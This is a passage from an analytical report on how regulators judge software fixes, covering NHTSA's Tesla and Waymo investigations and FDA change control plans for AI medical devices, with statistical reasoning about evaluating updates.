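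The recall covered 376,241 cars in the United States, 99% of which already had the new software. It mainly added information. Tesla planned to mail letters to owners on March 25, 2025, 17 months after it began sending the fix, and had to start reporting how many cars had been fixed. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) lists 375,713 cars as fixed by April 2026, leaving 528 still to be fixed.

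NHTSA closed the case on June 25, 2026, and Quartz reported that the agency cited the recall. By then the agency had 128 owner complaints on file. The February 2024 escalation notice gives two figures, 115 and 124, so at most 13 complaints were added in the next 29 months. Publicity is a weaker objection here than in the braking case, because the recall letters would have prompted owners to complain if their cars were still failing. The software was also meant to stop a specific physical mechanism. This is the best evidence in any of the four cases that an update worked, although it could not repair circuit boards that had already failed, and those owners needed a new steering rack.

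Tesla's explanation does not fully match some owners' reports. Tesla said its design prevents the loss of power assistance while the car is moving, so a failure takes effect only when the car stops. The loss then continues when the car drives on, though the driver can still steer with more effort. This could explain why some owners noticed the fault at speed, but it does not easily explain reports of a steering wheel that would not turn at 75 miles an hour. If those reports were accurate, there may have been a second cause that the update did not address. The lack of new complaints makes that unlikely, but NHTSA does not appear to have published an answer.

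### Poor visibility

FSD relies only on cameras, whose view low sun, fog or dust can impair. Tesla therefore added what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. On October 17, 2024, after four crashes in such conditions, the agency opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 and said it would assess the timing, purpose and capabilities of any updates.

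By March 18, 2026, NHTSA was investigating nine crashes, one of which had killed a person in November 2023. FSD had either failed to recognise the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002, now covering 3.2 million cars.

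Tesla began developing an update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash under the Standing General Order. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency still did not know 21 months later when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also described limits in its internal data and labelling that kept it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believed that crashes might be under-reported for parts of the period.

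NHTSA said its concern covered the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". As with Autopilot, a defect defined this broadly does not disappear when Tesla releases a new version. In this case, though, NHTSA chose the broad definition before it had the facts about the new version, so the engineering analysis still has to test whether the concern applies to that version.

### Would the update have prevented the crashes?

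Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them if the cars had been running it. Tesla's method is not public, but for a counterfactual test like this, engineers would normally replay the recorded camera footage through the new software, note when it recognises the problem, and compare that moment with the impact. At 70 miles an hour, a warning three seconds before impact gives the driver about 300 feet, while a warning half a second before gives about 50 feet and is nearly useless.

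The appeal of the test is that it does not require waiting for new crashes, since replaying nine recordings takes far less time.

It has several weaknesses, though. "May have affected" is a much lower standard than "would have prevented", since a slightly earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it. A recording also cannot show how the driver would have reacted. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a replay could count a warning that a real driver would have missed. And after the point where the new software would have braked or steered differently, the footage no longer matches what the car's cameras would have recorded.

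Replaying old crashes also cannot reveal crashes that the new software causes. Making a system more sensitive to glare may produce more false alarms, which lead drivers to ignore it, while making it less sensitive, perhaps to reduce unnecessary braking, may cause it to miss real hazards. In the phantom braking case, complaints about false braking would fall whether the software had become better at detecting hazards or just less likely to brake.

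The sample is also small, and it is not random because it includes only crashes that Tesla or the press reported. Even in a random sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The result is still useful because most of these weaknesses make the update look better than it is, and Tesla, which did the analysis, had no reason to understate the benefit. Its conclusion that the update would probably have made no difference in six of the nine crashes is fairly strong evidence that the update is not a complete fix. A favorable result from the same test would be much weaker evidence that an update was good enough to close a case.

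NHTSA also said it would analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. If any of those cars had the update, the incidents would be a direct test of it.

### Where the visibility case stands

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). For each crash, it asked for the FSD version, the firmware and whether the car had either of two named updates. One is "direct photon counting", a technique Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call eliminates the camera's glare problem. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether direct photon counting would have improved the system's response in each crash, or to explain why it could not assess this. So the agency is using the counterfactual test itself, but on a second update and with the version data it lacked in March.

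Other requests address the weaknesses of such a test. NHTSA asked how often the detection software had raised correct alarms, raised false alarms and missed real problems. It also asked what trade-offs Tesla had observed when reducing false braking in poor visibility since April 2023. As in the Autopilot query, it requested monthly mileage and Tesla's reasons for not filing a recall over any relevant change. This time the mileage was to start from July 2024 and be split by driving mode.

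Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, including those about the crashes, the list of changes and the false-braking trade-offs, and the agency extended that deadline to September 23, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). As of early December 2026, NHTSA appears to have published no later step, and Tesla has apparently not filed a recall. The 18-month target for completing an engineering analysis would fall in September 2027.

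A separate preliminary evaluation, PE25012, also appears to remain open. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported it in October 2025, after 58 incidents of cars on FSD running red lights or breaking other traffic laws. In the latest public step, NHTSA (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for some answers to April 13, 2026.

### Why three cases closed and one did not

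| Case | Harm on record | Evidence that the fix worked | What NHTSA knew about versions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | No crashes | Complaints fell, but so did publicity | Names of two updates; asked for the version at each incident | Closed without action by Tesla |
| Remote parking | 97 minor crashes, no injuries | No published count before and after | Dates of all six updates, which every owner received | Closed with updates |
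| Power steering | One crash, no injuries, more than 50 cars towed | Known mechanism, at most 13 more owner complaints in 29 months | Release number, and 99% of cars had it | Closed after a recall |
| FSD in poor visibility | Nine crashes, one fatal | Tesla's analysis that three of nine might have been affected | Neither the release date nor the cars | Escalated |

Severity explains the outcomes best. NHTSA closed both the braking and parking cases because it judged the hazard low. The snow crashes in the parking case resemble the FSD crashes, because in both the car did not detect that its cameras could not see. The difference is that the car using Summon bumped into an empty parked vehicle, while a person died in an FSD crash.

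Evidence that the fix worked is a less reliable way to tell the closed cases from the escalated one. NHTSA closed the parking case without publishing any such evidence, and the evidence in the braking case is ambiguous. The agency apparently does not need to know whether an update worked if severity is low enough.

The only case NHTSA escalated is the one in which it could not tell which cars had the update. But that case is also the deadliest, and four cases are too few to tell whether the missing version data or the severity explains the escalation. NHTSA would probably have escalated the FSD case even with a complete version history, given a death and Tesla's own estimate of three in nine. It would probably have closed the parking case even with gaps in the history. Version data probably matters more for what the agency can conclude than for whether it keeps investigating.

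NHTSA can still close an investigation after escalating it. It escalated the steering case too, after a fix had begun to reach cars, and closed it 29 months later because of a recall. The FSD case could end the same way.

### What closing a case means

NHTSA ended both the braking and the parking summaries by stating that closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding" that no safety defect exists. It also reserved the right to act again. A closure therefore means that the agency has stopped investigating, given what it knows and its other work, and a manufacturer that presents it as proof of safety overstates what NHTSA decided.

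The wording is standard. NHTSA used the same sentence when it closed a case about missing steering wheel fasteners, in which it had found no sign of the defect beyond the two incidents that prompted the case. The cars had by then been driven an average of 33,000 miles, and the agency reasoned that any other missing fastener would almost certainly have come to light. The caveat is nearly a formality in the fastener case but important in the braking case, because Tesla can change the braking software again at any time.

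### A quick fix or a missing finding

The three closures may mean that NHTSA got the repairs without having to force them. Tesla released its first fix for each fault within three months of the investigation's start, and within nine days for remote parking. A formal finding would have taken much longer, and going to court over scraped bumpers would have been a poor use of resources for an agency that had lost about 30% of its staff.

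It is less clear that the investigations caused the fixes. Tesla began its own inquiry into the steering complaints in spring 2023, before NHTSA opened the case, and a foreign regulator prompted the recall. Tesla had probably also started work on the Summon update before that case opened, since nine days is a short time to write, test and release a camera check. An approaching investigation may have hurried Tesla, but the dates are not enough to tell.

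The closures can also be read as depriving the public of a finding. The braking and parking fixes, like Tesla's non-remedy updates to Autopilot, came without the notices and completion figures that accompany a recall. No published document establishes whether the 2022 updates reduced false braking, or whether a moving Tesla could lose its steering. Those answers would help other carmakers considering a camera-only system and investigators in later cases.

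Outsiders cannot easily work out the answers themselves. In a letter to NHTSA published in June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal said that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of crashes it reports under the Standing General Order (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. The senators are long-standing critics of Tesla and were mainly objecting to its safety advertising, but the missing mileage is a real gap, and NHTSA has acknowledged that the data are not adjusted for it.

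For remote parking, the first reading is more convincing. The harm was minor, the updates are on record, and a formal finding would have added little. The steering case is less comfortable because owners described a dangerous failure that Tesla said could not happen, even though the recall and the low number of new complaints make a remaining danger unlikely. The loss was most avoidable in the braking case. NHTSA had asked Tesla in 2024 for the software version at each incident, and a table of incidents and miles driven by version would have shown owners whether the updates worked. Tesla would probably have asked the agency to keep the underlying data confidential, as it did with its Autopilot answers.

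## Waymo and school buses: violations after the software fix

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, replaced the software under investigation within 31 days of NHTSA opening its case. Its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and a year later the agency was investigating the fix itself. The evidence is better than in the Tesla cases because Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one runs, and because some records of violations come from the Austin, Texas, school district rather than from Waymo. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

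### A fix in 31 days

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with no one in the driver's seat approached a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE25013 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) based on one media report of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

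Waymo's engineers found a cause of the violations in October, and Waymo described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo wrote that these features had not caused such violations before, but a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

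| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August 20 release reaches most of the fleet |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens PE25013 |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| November 20 | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours |
| November 24 | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
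| December 2 | Waymo decides to recall |
| December 3 | NHTSA sends its detailed questions |
| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 cars |
| January 23, 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an inquiry |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query |

Waymo filed the recall 23 days after it had finished installing the remedy. Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office, had prompted the recall by asking in an email whether Waymo had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The recall required no letters to owners and no repair schedule, because Waymo owned every car and had already updated them all. An earlier Waymo recall also came after the software update. In May 2025 the company recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates and chains, which it said it had addressed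 with an update the previous November (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*).

A recall filed this late repairs nothing, but it puts the defect, its cause and the affected releases on the public record, which Tesla did not do for its ordinary Autopilot updates. It also ties the remedy to one dated release, so investigators can tell whether an incident happened before or after the fix. The drawback is that Waymo defined the defect nearly six weeks before its answers to NHTSA's questions were due.

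### Which violations came after the fix

Austin's cameras recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Austin ISD complained in its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of them happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

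Waymo only began the rollout on November 5 and took 12 days to finish it, so any of the cars in those five violations may still have had the old software. The violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but they are weak evidence about the new release. Several news reports, including Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, nevertheless counted them as failures of the fix.

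| Period | Software on the cars | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to Waymo's letter of November 5 | August release or older | 14 |
| After the letter, to November 14 | Old or fixed, depending on the car | 5 |
| November 17 to March 25, 2026 | Fixed release or later | At least 7 |

The seven later violations occurred on December 1, 11, 12 and 19, January 12 and 14, and March 25. A school official said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus on December 1 had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. The count through January 12 matches the district's total of 24, although *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives 23 at the end of January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* is the source for the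 March violation.

The December recall installed no new software, so the violations before and after December 10 are all failures of the same remedy, the November update. Some accounts instead count the update and the recall as two failed fixes. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who had questioned Tesla's Autopilot remedy, also counts two in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* and asks why anyone should believe a third.

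Violations fell from 1.5 a week before the fix to about 0.5 per school week afterwards. The update clearly did not eliminate violations, but a drop of two thirds is too large to be due to chance, so the update probably helped, unless Waymo's cars were also meeting far fewer buses.

The violations may have continued partly because the fix dealt with only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, leaving at least seven unexplained. The recall covers cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off too soon, but as Koopman points out, many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed. Atlanta's schools also told Blad they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests some came before the August release. Waymo said the November update contained other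 improvements around school buses, but the recall report does not describe them.

### The wrong answer on January 12

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to describe the best-documented violation after the fix. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car came towards a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, a four-lane road in Austin. The Waymo initially behaved correctly and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

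The Waymo car sent a query to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another car followed, bringing the total to six vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

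The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It also has not published what the agent could see or how long the agent took to decide. If the camera view was poor, blaming only the agent would miss most of the problem.

Waymo could respond by retraining its agents, giving them a better view of the stop arm, or asking a second agent to confirm. It could also program the car to wait until the bus leaves, whatever the agent answers. Only the last of these is clearly a change to the driving software. The others would change how the service behaves around school buses without changing the car's software version, so an investigator who logged only version numbers would miss them.

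NHTSA had asked about Waymo's remote agents nearly six weeks before the January incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency requested the criteria by which an agent may let a car pass a stopped bus, video of any agent's involvement, and an account of how Waymo changes the agents' interface. Waymo has also treated its operations as part of the product. In its 2026 recall concerning flooded roads, it defined the defective system as the one in use "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

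### How many clean encounters are enough

To judge a fix, investigators need to know how many violations the cars commit per stopped school bus they encounter. NHTSA asked for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, but neither the agency nor Waymo appears to have published the answer. The closest public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who told a local news station that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

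Suppose a car fails at each encounter with probability *p*, independently of other encounters. The chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean encounters therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3 in 1,000.

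The bound should be compared with a human rate. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations to drivers of all kinds by mid-January, or about one per bus every six school days. If a bus makes 40 stops a day, which is a guess, that is about one violation for every 250 stops. More than one driver usually has to stop for the bus, so the rate per driver is lower, perhaps one in 500 if two cars meet the bus each time.

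| Human failure rate to beat | Clean encounters needed | Time at 2,000 encounters a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 250 | 750 | Under 1 week |
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | Under 1 week |
| 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 | About 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 weeks |

Crashes are too rare to be useful for comparing two monthly versions of a car's software, but a fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week could test each release against human drivers before the next one replaced it. With a release every four weeks, 8,000 encounters without a violation would put an upper bound of about one in 2,700 on the failure rate. To prove a much lower rate, Waymo would have to pool several versions and assume that they behave alike, which proved false in August.

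The 3 in the rule applies only to a record with no failures. One failure raises it to about 4.7, and seven raise it to about 13. The rule also assumes that the encounters tested resemble those to come, but a fleet could handle thousands of buses correctly on quiet streets and still fail at one approached from the side. Small tests prove little. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. If each car had made a run every five minutes without a failure, the 96 runs would still have been consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

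### Better than human drivers?

Waymo said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, Axios reported, and on that basis it refused to suspend service during school hours. Peña repeated the claim in January, adding that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but Waymo published neither those rates nor the rate for its own cars.

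In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman compares violations by vehicle and estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The area has roughly 700,000 residents with about two cars per household, so the 7,000 violations by human drivers make a rate of about 1%. Koopman also notes that 98% of the drivers cited did not receive a second citation, while Waymo kept receiving them.

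That figure is probably too high. Based on NHTSA's fleet and mileage figures, a robotaxi covers roughly 650 to 1,000 miles a week, while a private car covers perhaps 250. Adjusting for mileage cuts the gap to between three and five times. Private cars do much of their driving at commuting hours, when school buses are out, which would widen the gap again. Nineteen of the 24 violations came before Waymo had finished the rollout, so the comparison mostly describes the old software and cannot refute a claim about the new software.

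Still, Waymo made the claim and has the data to prove it, so its silence on the rates is a reason to doubt it. The Austin cameras would allow a fair test because they record both human drivers and robotaxis. Waymo's logs could show how many Austin school buses its cars met, and a sample of the camera video could be used to estimate the number for other drivers.

Koopman's argument about past mileage is stronger. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but he argues that those miles are weak evidence about the current version because most were driven on other software. According to Waymo, a change to prediction in the August release produced a fault that the earlier miles had not revealed, which supports his argument.

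### What NHTSA and the NTSB have found

Neither agency had reached a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA replaced its preliminary evaluation with recall query RQ26006 on November 6, 385 days after the evaluation began. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Citing the agency's filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but that the agency keeps the total confidential.

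The published Austin violations do not show a majority after the fix, since 19 came before it and only seven are known from after it. NHTSA must be working from a different set, probably one that includes incidents from Waymo's own records. A majority after the fix would not mean that the fix made things worse, because the August release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the fixed software and its successors had been on the road for nearly a year when the query opened. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from NHTSA's statement without the date of the last incident it counted.

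Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The rule of three also works with weeks instead of encounters, so about 20 school weeks in Austin without a citation would put the upper bound at 0.15 citations a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. That would indicate a real improvement, because every school bus in Austin has a camera. A lack of citations is much weaker evidence elsewhere. The first failure Waymo identified, on September 22, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

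If Waymo is right, the improvement came at least four months after the recall remedy, so a later change probably caused it. NHTSA would then be judging a remedy that Waymo has already replaced, on a shrinking part of the fleet. The query covers 2,895 cars with the fifth-generation system, nearly three quarters of the cars Waymo owns (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

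The NTSB works more slowly and cannot order a recall. It issued its preliminary facts in March 2026, and Koopman expected a final report between January 2027 and January 2028, 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began. Waymo will have changed its software many times by then, but recommendations on how companies should train remote agents, or on when a car should ignore their advice, would still apply.

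## Medical devices with AI in the United States: changes approved in advance

NHTSA usually learned about Tesla's and Waymo's updates after the companies had released them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, so when it authorises a device that uses AI, it has to decide at that point whether the authorisation also covers later versions.

A regulator can authorise only the version of an algorithm it examined, known as a locked algorithm, or it can authorise an adaptive one that continues to learn. Boris Babic and three co-authors called this choice the "update problem" in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science* in 2019. Locking keeps the evidence matched to the product. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from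 the version FDA reviewed.

A locked algorithm can get worse over time even though its code stays the same, because hospitals buy new scanners and doctors revise how they diagnose a disease. Locking also keeps improvements from patients. An adaptive algorithm may keep up with changes in equipment and practice, but it may also learn from bad data, and two hospitals that bought the same product may end up with different versions. Babic and his co-authors wanted regulators to put risk monitoring first. FDA proposed another compromise in a 2019 discussion paper, in which the maker would describe future changes in advance and FDA would review the description along with the device.

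### The older rule: the maker decides

FDA has three main routes to market. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Most other devices that need a review go through premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route.

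After FDA authorises a device, the maker judges whether a change is big enough to require going back to the agency. A 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in the intended use. The maker of a device with premarket approval generally has to go back to FDA for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. Makers record smaller changes in their own files, and holders of premarket approvals also report them to FDA periodically.

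The rule's weak point is the phrase "could significantly affect", because the maker interprets it first and has a commercial reason to interpret it narrowly. Retraining an AI model is usually meant to change its performance, so even a scrupulous company might have to file a new submission for nearly every retraining.

### What a change control plan contains

On December 29, 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under this section, a maker needs no new submission for a change consistent with a predetermined change control plan that FDA has approved or cleared. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot obtain authorisation by promising to fix a fault later. FDA may require the maker to meet performance requirements for each change and to notify the agency if the device does not work as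 intended under the plan.

The section also lets competitors use only the version from before the planned changes as a predicate, which keeps companies from building chains of equivalence on versions that FDA never examined.

FDA explains what it expects in guidance that is not legally binding. The latest version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts described in the final 2024 version. According to Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory expert, the 2024 version had changed little from the 2023 draft, except that its title was broadened from machine learning to all AI.

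The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the maker expects to make it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Examples are retraining on new data from the same kind of patient, accepting images from another make of scanner, or extending a claim to a subgroup that the original data covered poorly. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker must also state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider automatic changes, but it suggests that the maker limit how far they can go.

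The second part, the modification protocol, covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks set beforehand. The maker should test the whole device, including the functions it did not mean to change, and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original matters because losses can add up over several updates. Suppose each new version were compared only with the one before it, and passed if its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, was no more than 10 percentage points lower. Three updates could then take sensitivity from 41% to 11% without failing a test.

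If a change fails testing and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the result and not making the change. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Two changes may each be harmless but cause problems together, for example if one makes the software more sensitive to faint shadows and the other lets it accept scans from a noisier machine.

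### What FDA reviews, and changes outside the plan

FDA reviews the maker's plan for changes together with the device, before sale, and has to reach a conclusion about every change listed. If the maker cannot resolve FDA's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Once FDA has authorised a plan, it does not intend to reassess whether the changes made under it were adequate, and asks only for a summary of them when the maker next files a submission.

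If a change is not in the plan, the older rule applies and the maker decides whether the change needs a submission. If a change is in the plan but the maker did not test it as promised, it will probably need a submission, because the plan lists only changes significant enough to have otherwise required one. Straying from the plan can make the device legally adulterated and misbranded, which allows FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. FDA also expects nearly any revision to the plan to need a new submission.

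### An example: software for diagnosing lung scarring

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 and cleared a change control plan for it on November 7, 2025. The FDA's database lists the submission as received on June 30, so the review took 130 days. At that pace, a company that filed for one update at a time could release two or three a year.

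According to the clearance documents in FDA (2025), the plan permits three kinds of change: a new model architecture, new training data, and additional inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. The software must keep using the scan itself.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared version 2 with version 1 on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The team, which includes Imvaria's chief executive, writes that FDA authorised the plan with the original device, but FDA's letter dates it to the later clearance. Version 2 adds a second model that reads the scan together with age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Specificity in the table is the share of patients without IPF whom the software did not flag.

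| | Floor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 points worse than version 1 on either measure, and it passed easily. The 30% floor is the stricter of the two sensitivity tests. To show at the usual 5% level that its true sensitivity is above 30%, a version has to catch at least 33 of the 83 patients, or 40%. Version 1 caught 34, so a new version that caught only two fewer would have failed.

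The improvement is small. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. The results are good evidence that the update did no serious harm on these scans, but weak evidence that it helped.

The age of the scans is a bigger worry. In its review of the original device, *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA noted that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, and that both imaging and the rules for diagnosing IPF had changed since. It also disagreed with the study's main goals. The maker had compared the software's sensitivity with that of a cautious panel of experts, who caught 13% of the IPF patients, and its specificity with a fixed 80%, so each comparison favoured the software. FDA concluded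 that the device offered a "small probable benefit" and required a study with modern scans after the device went on sale, but the maker then tested version 2 on the old ones.

A plan should also provide for returning to the earlier version. Fibresolve does this for individual patients by using version 1 when age, sex or lung capacity is missing, as it did for 29 of the 300. Neither the paper nor FDA's public summary appears to contain a rule for withdrawing version 2 everywhere if it performs poorly in hospitals. Under one possible rule, the maker would follow the first 100 patients whom doctors diagnose with IPF after the release, and return to version 1 if version 2 had flagged 35 or fewer of them. If version 2 still detects 45% of cases, this rule would withdraw it by mistake about 3% of the time. If its sensitivity has dropped to 30%, the rule would lead to its withdrawal about 88% of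 the time.

This takes a long time. If 28% of patients have IPF, as in the test set, the maker needs about 360 patients to find 100 cases. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis in that group was 213 days. The diagnoses may also not be fully independent of the software, because some doctors will have seen its answer before deciding.

### How common the plans are, and what the public can see

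*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024, about 17%, had a change control plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and most predate the final guidance. The approach is spreading abroad, though. In 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how other agencies can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, and the EU's AI Act has a similar clause.

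FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance a change must reach and how users will hear about it. Companies may leave out trade secrets. Fibresolve's public summary lists the three kinds of change and commits the company to testing them to the same standards as the original device, but it omits the floors and the 10-point margin. The company published those numbers in a paper nearly nine months later, so a hospital that read only the clearance could not tell how much worse an update was allowed to be.

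The summaries also often omit baseline data. Only 44% of the 2024 summaries reported patients' sex, and only 16% reported their race or ethnicity. Without this information, outsiders cannot check whether an update that improved average performance made the device worse for one group.

Few published studies appear to compare a device before and after an update under a plan, so there is little evidence on whether these updates generally improve care. The Fibresolve study comes from a company that would benefit from a favorable result.

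### Only the changes someone foresaw

Critics object that a plan can cover only changes the maker thought of in advance, and that FDA is unpredictable about which changes it allows in a plan. FDA Law Blog's *Indeterminate Change* (2024) made the second complaint about a separate draft guidance for all devices. FDA had ruled out an example change involving hospital arrhythmia alarms, although the change seemed unlikely to add a new risk.

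The usual defense of these plans is that changes outside them can still go through the older route, and that without plans the submissions would pile up. A surgeons' society argued in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that this would delay improvements for patients. The defense is reasonable, but Fibresolve suggests that a plan can also be quite broad. "Model architecture modification" was enough to cover a new type of neural network, so the test provided most of the protection and the list of planned changes provided little.

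A planned change can also have an unforeseen effect, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. FDA's advice to test the whole device is meant to catch such failures, but it only helps if the test set includes the situations in which they occur.

### How a test set wears out

Testing both versions of Fibresolve on a fixed set of patients makes the comparison more precise. The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity is about 10 points wide. With two separate groups of the same size, it would have been about 30 points wide, too wide to show that version 2 was within 10 points of version 1.

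The set loses value each time the maker uses it to decide something. Suppose a candidate version is exactly 10 points worse than the original, and the test lets such a version through 5% of the time. A maker that keeps submitting equally bad candidates will eventually get one through. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ after *k* attempts:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one bad version passes |
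|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

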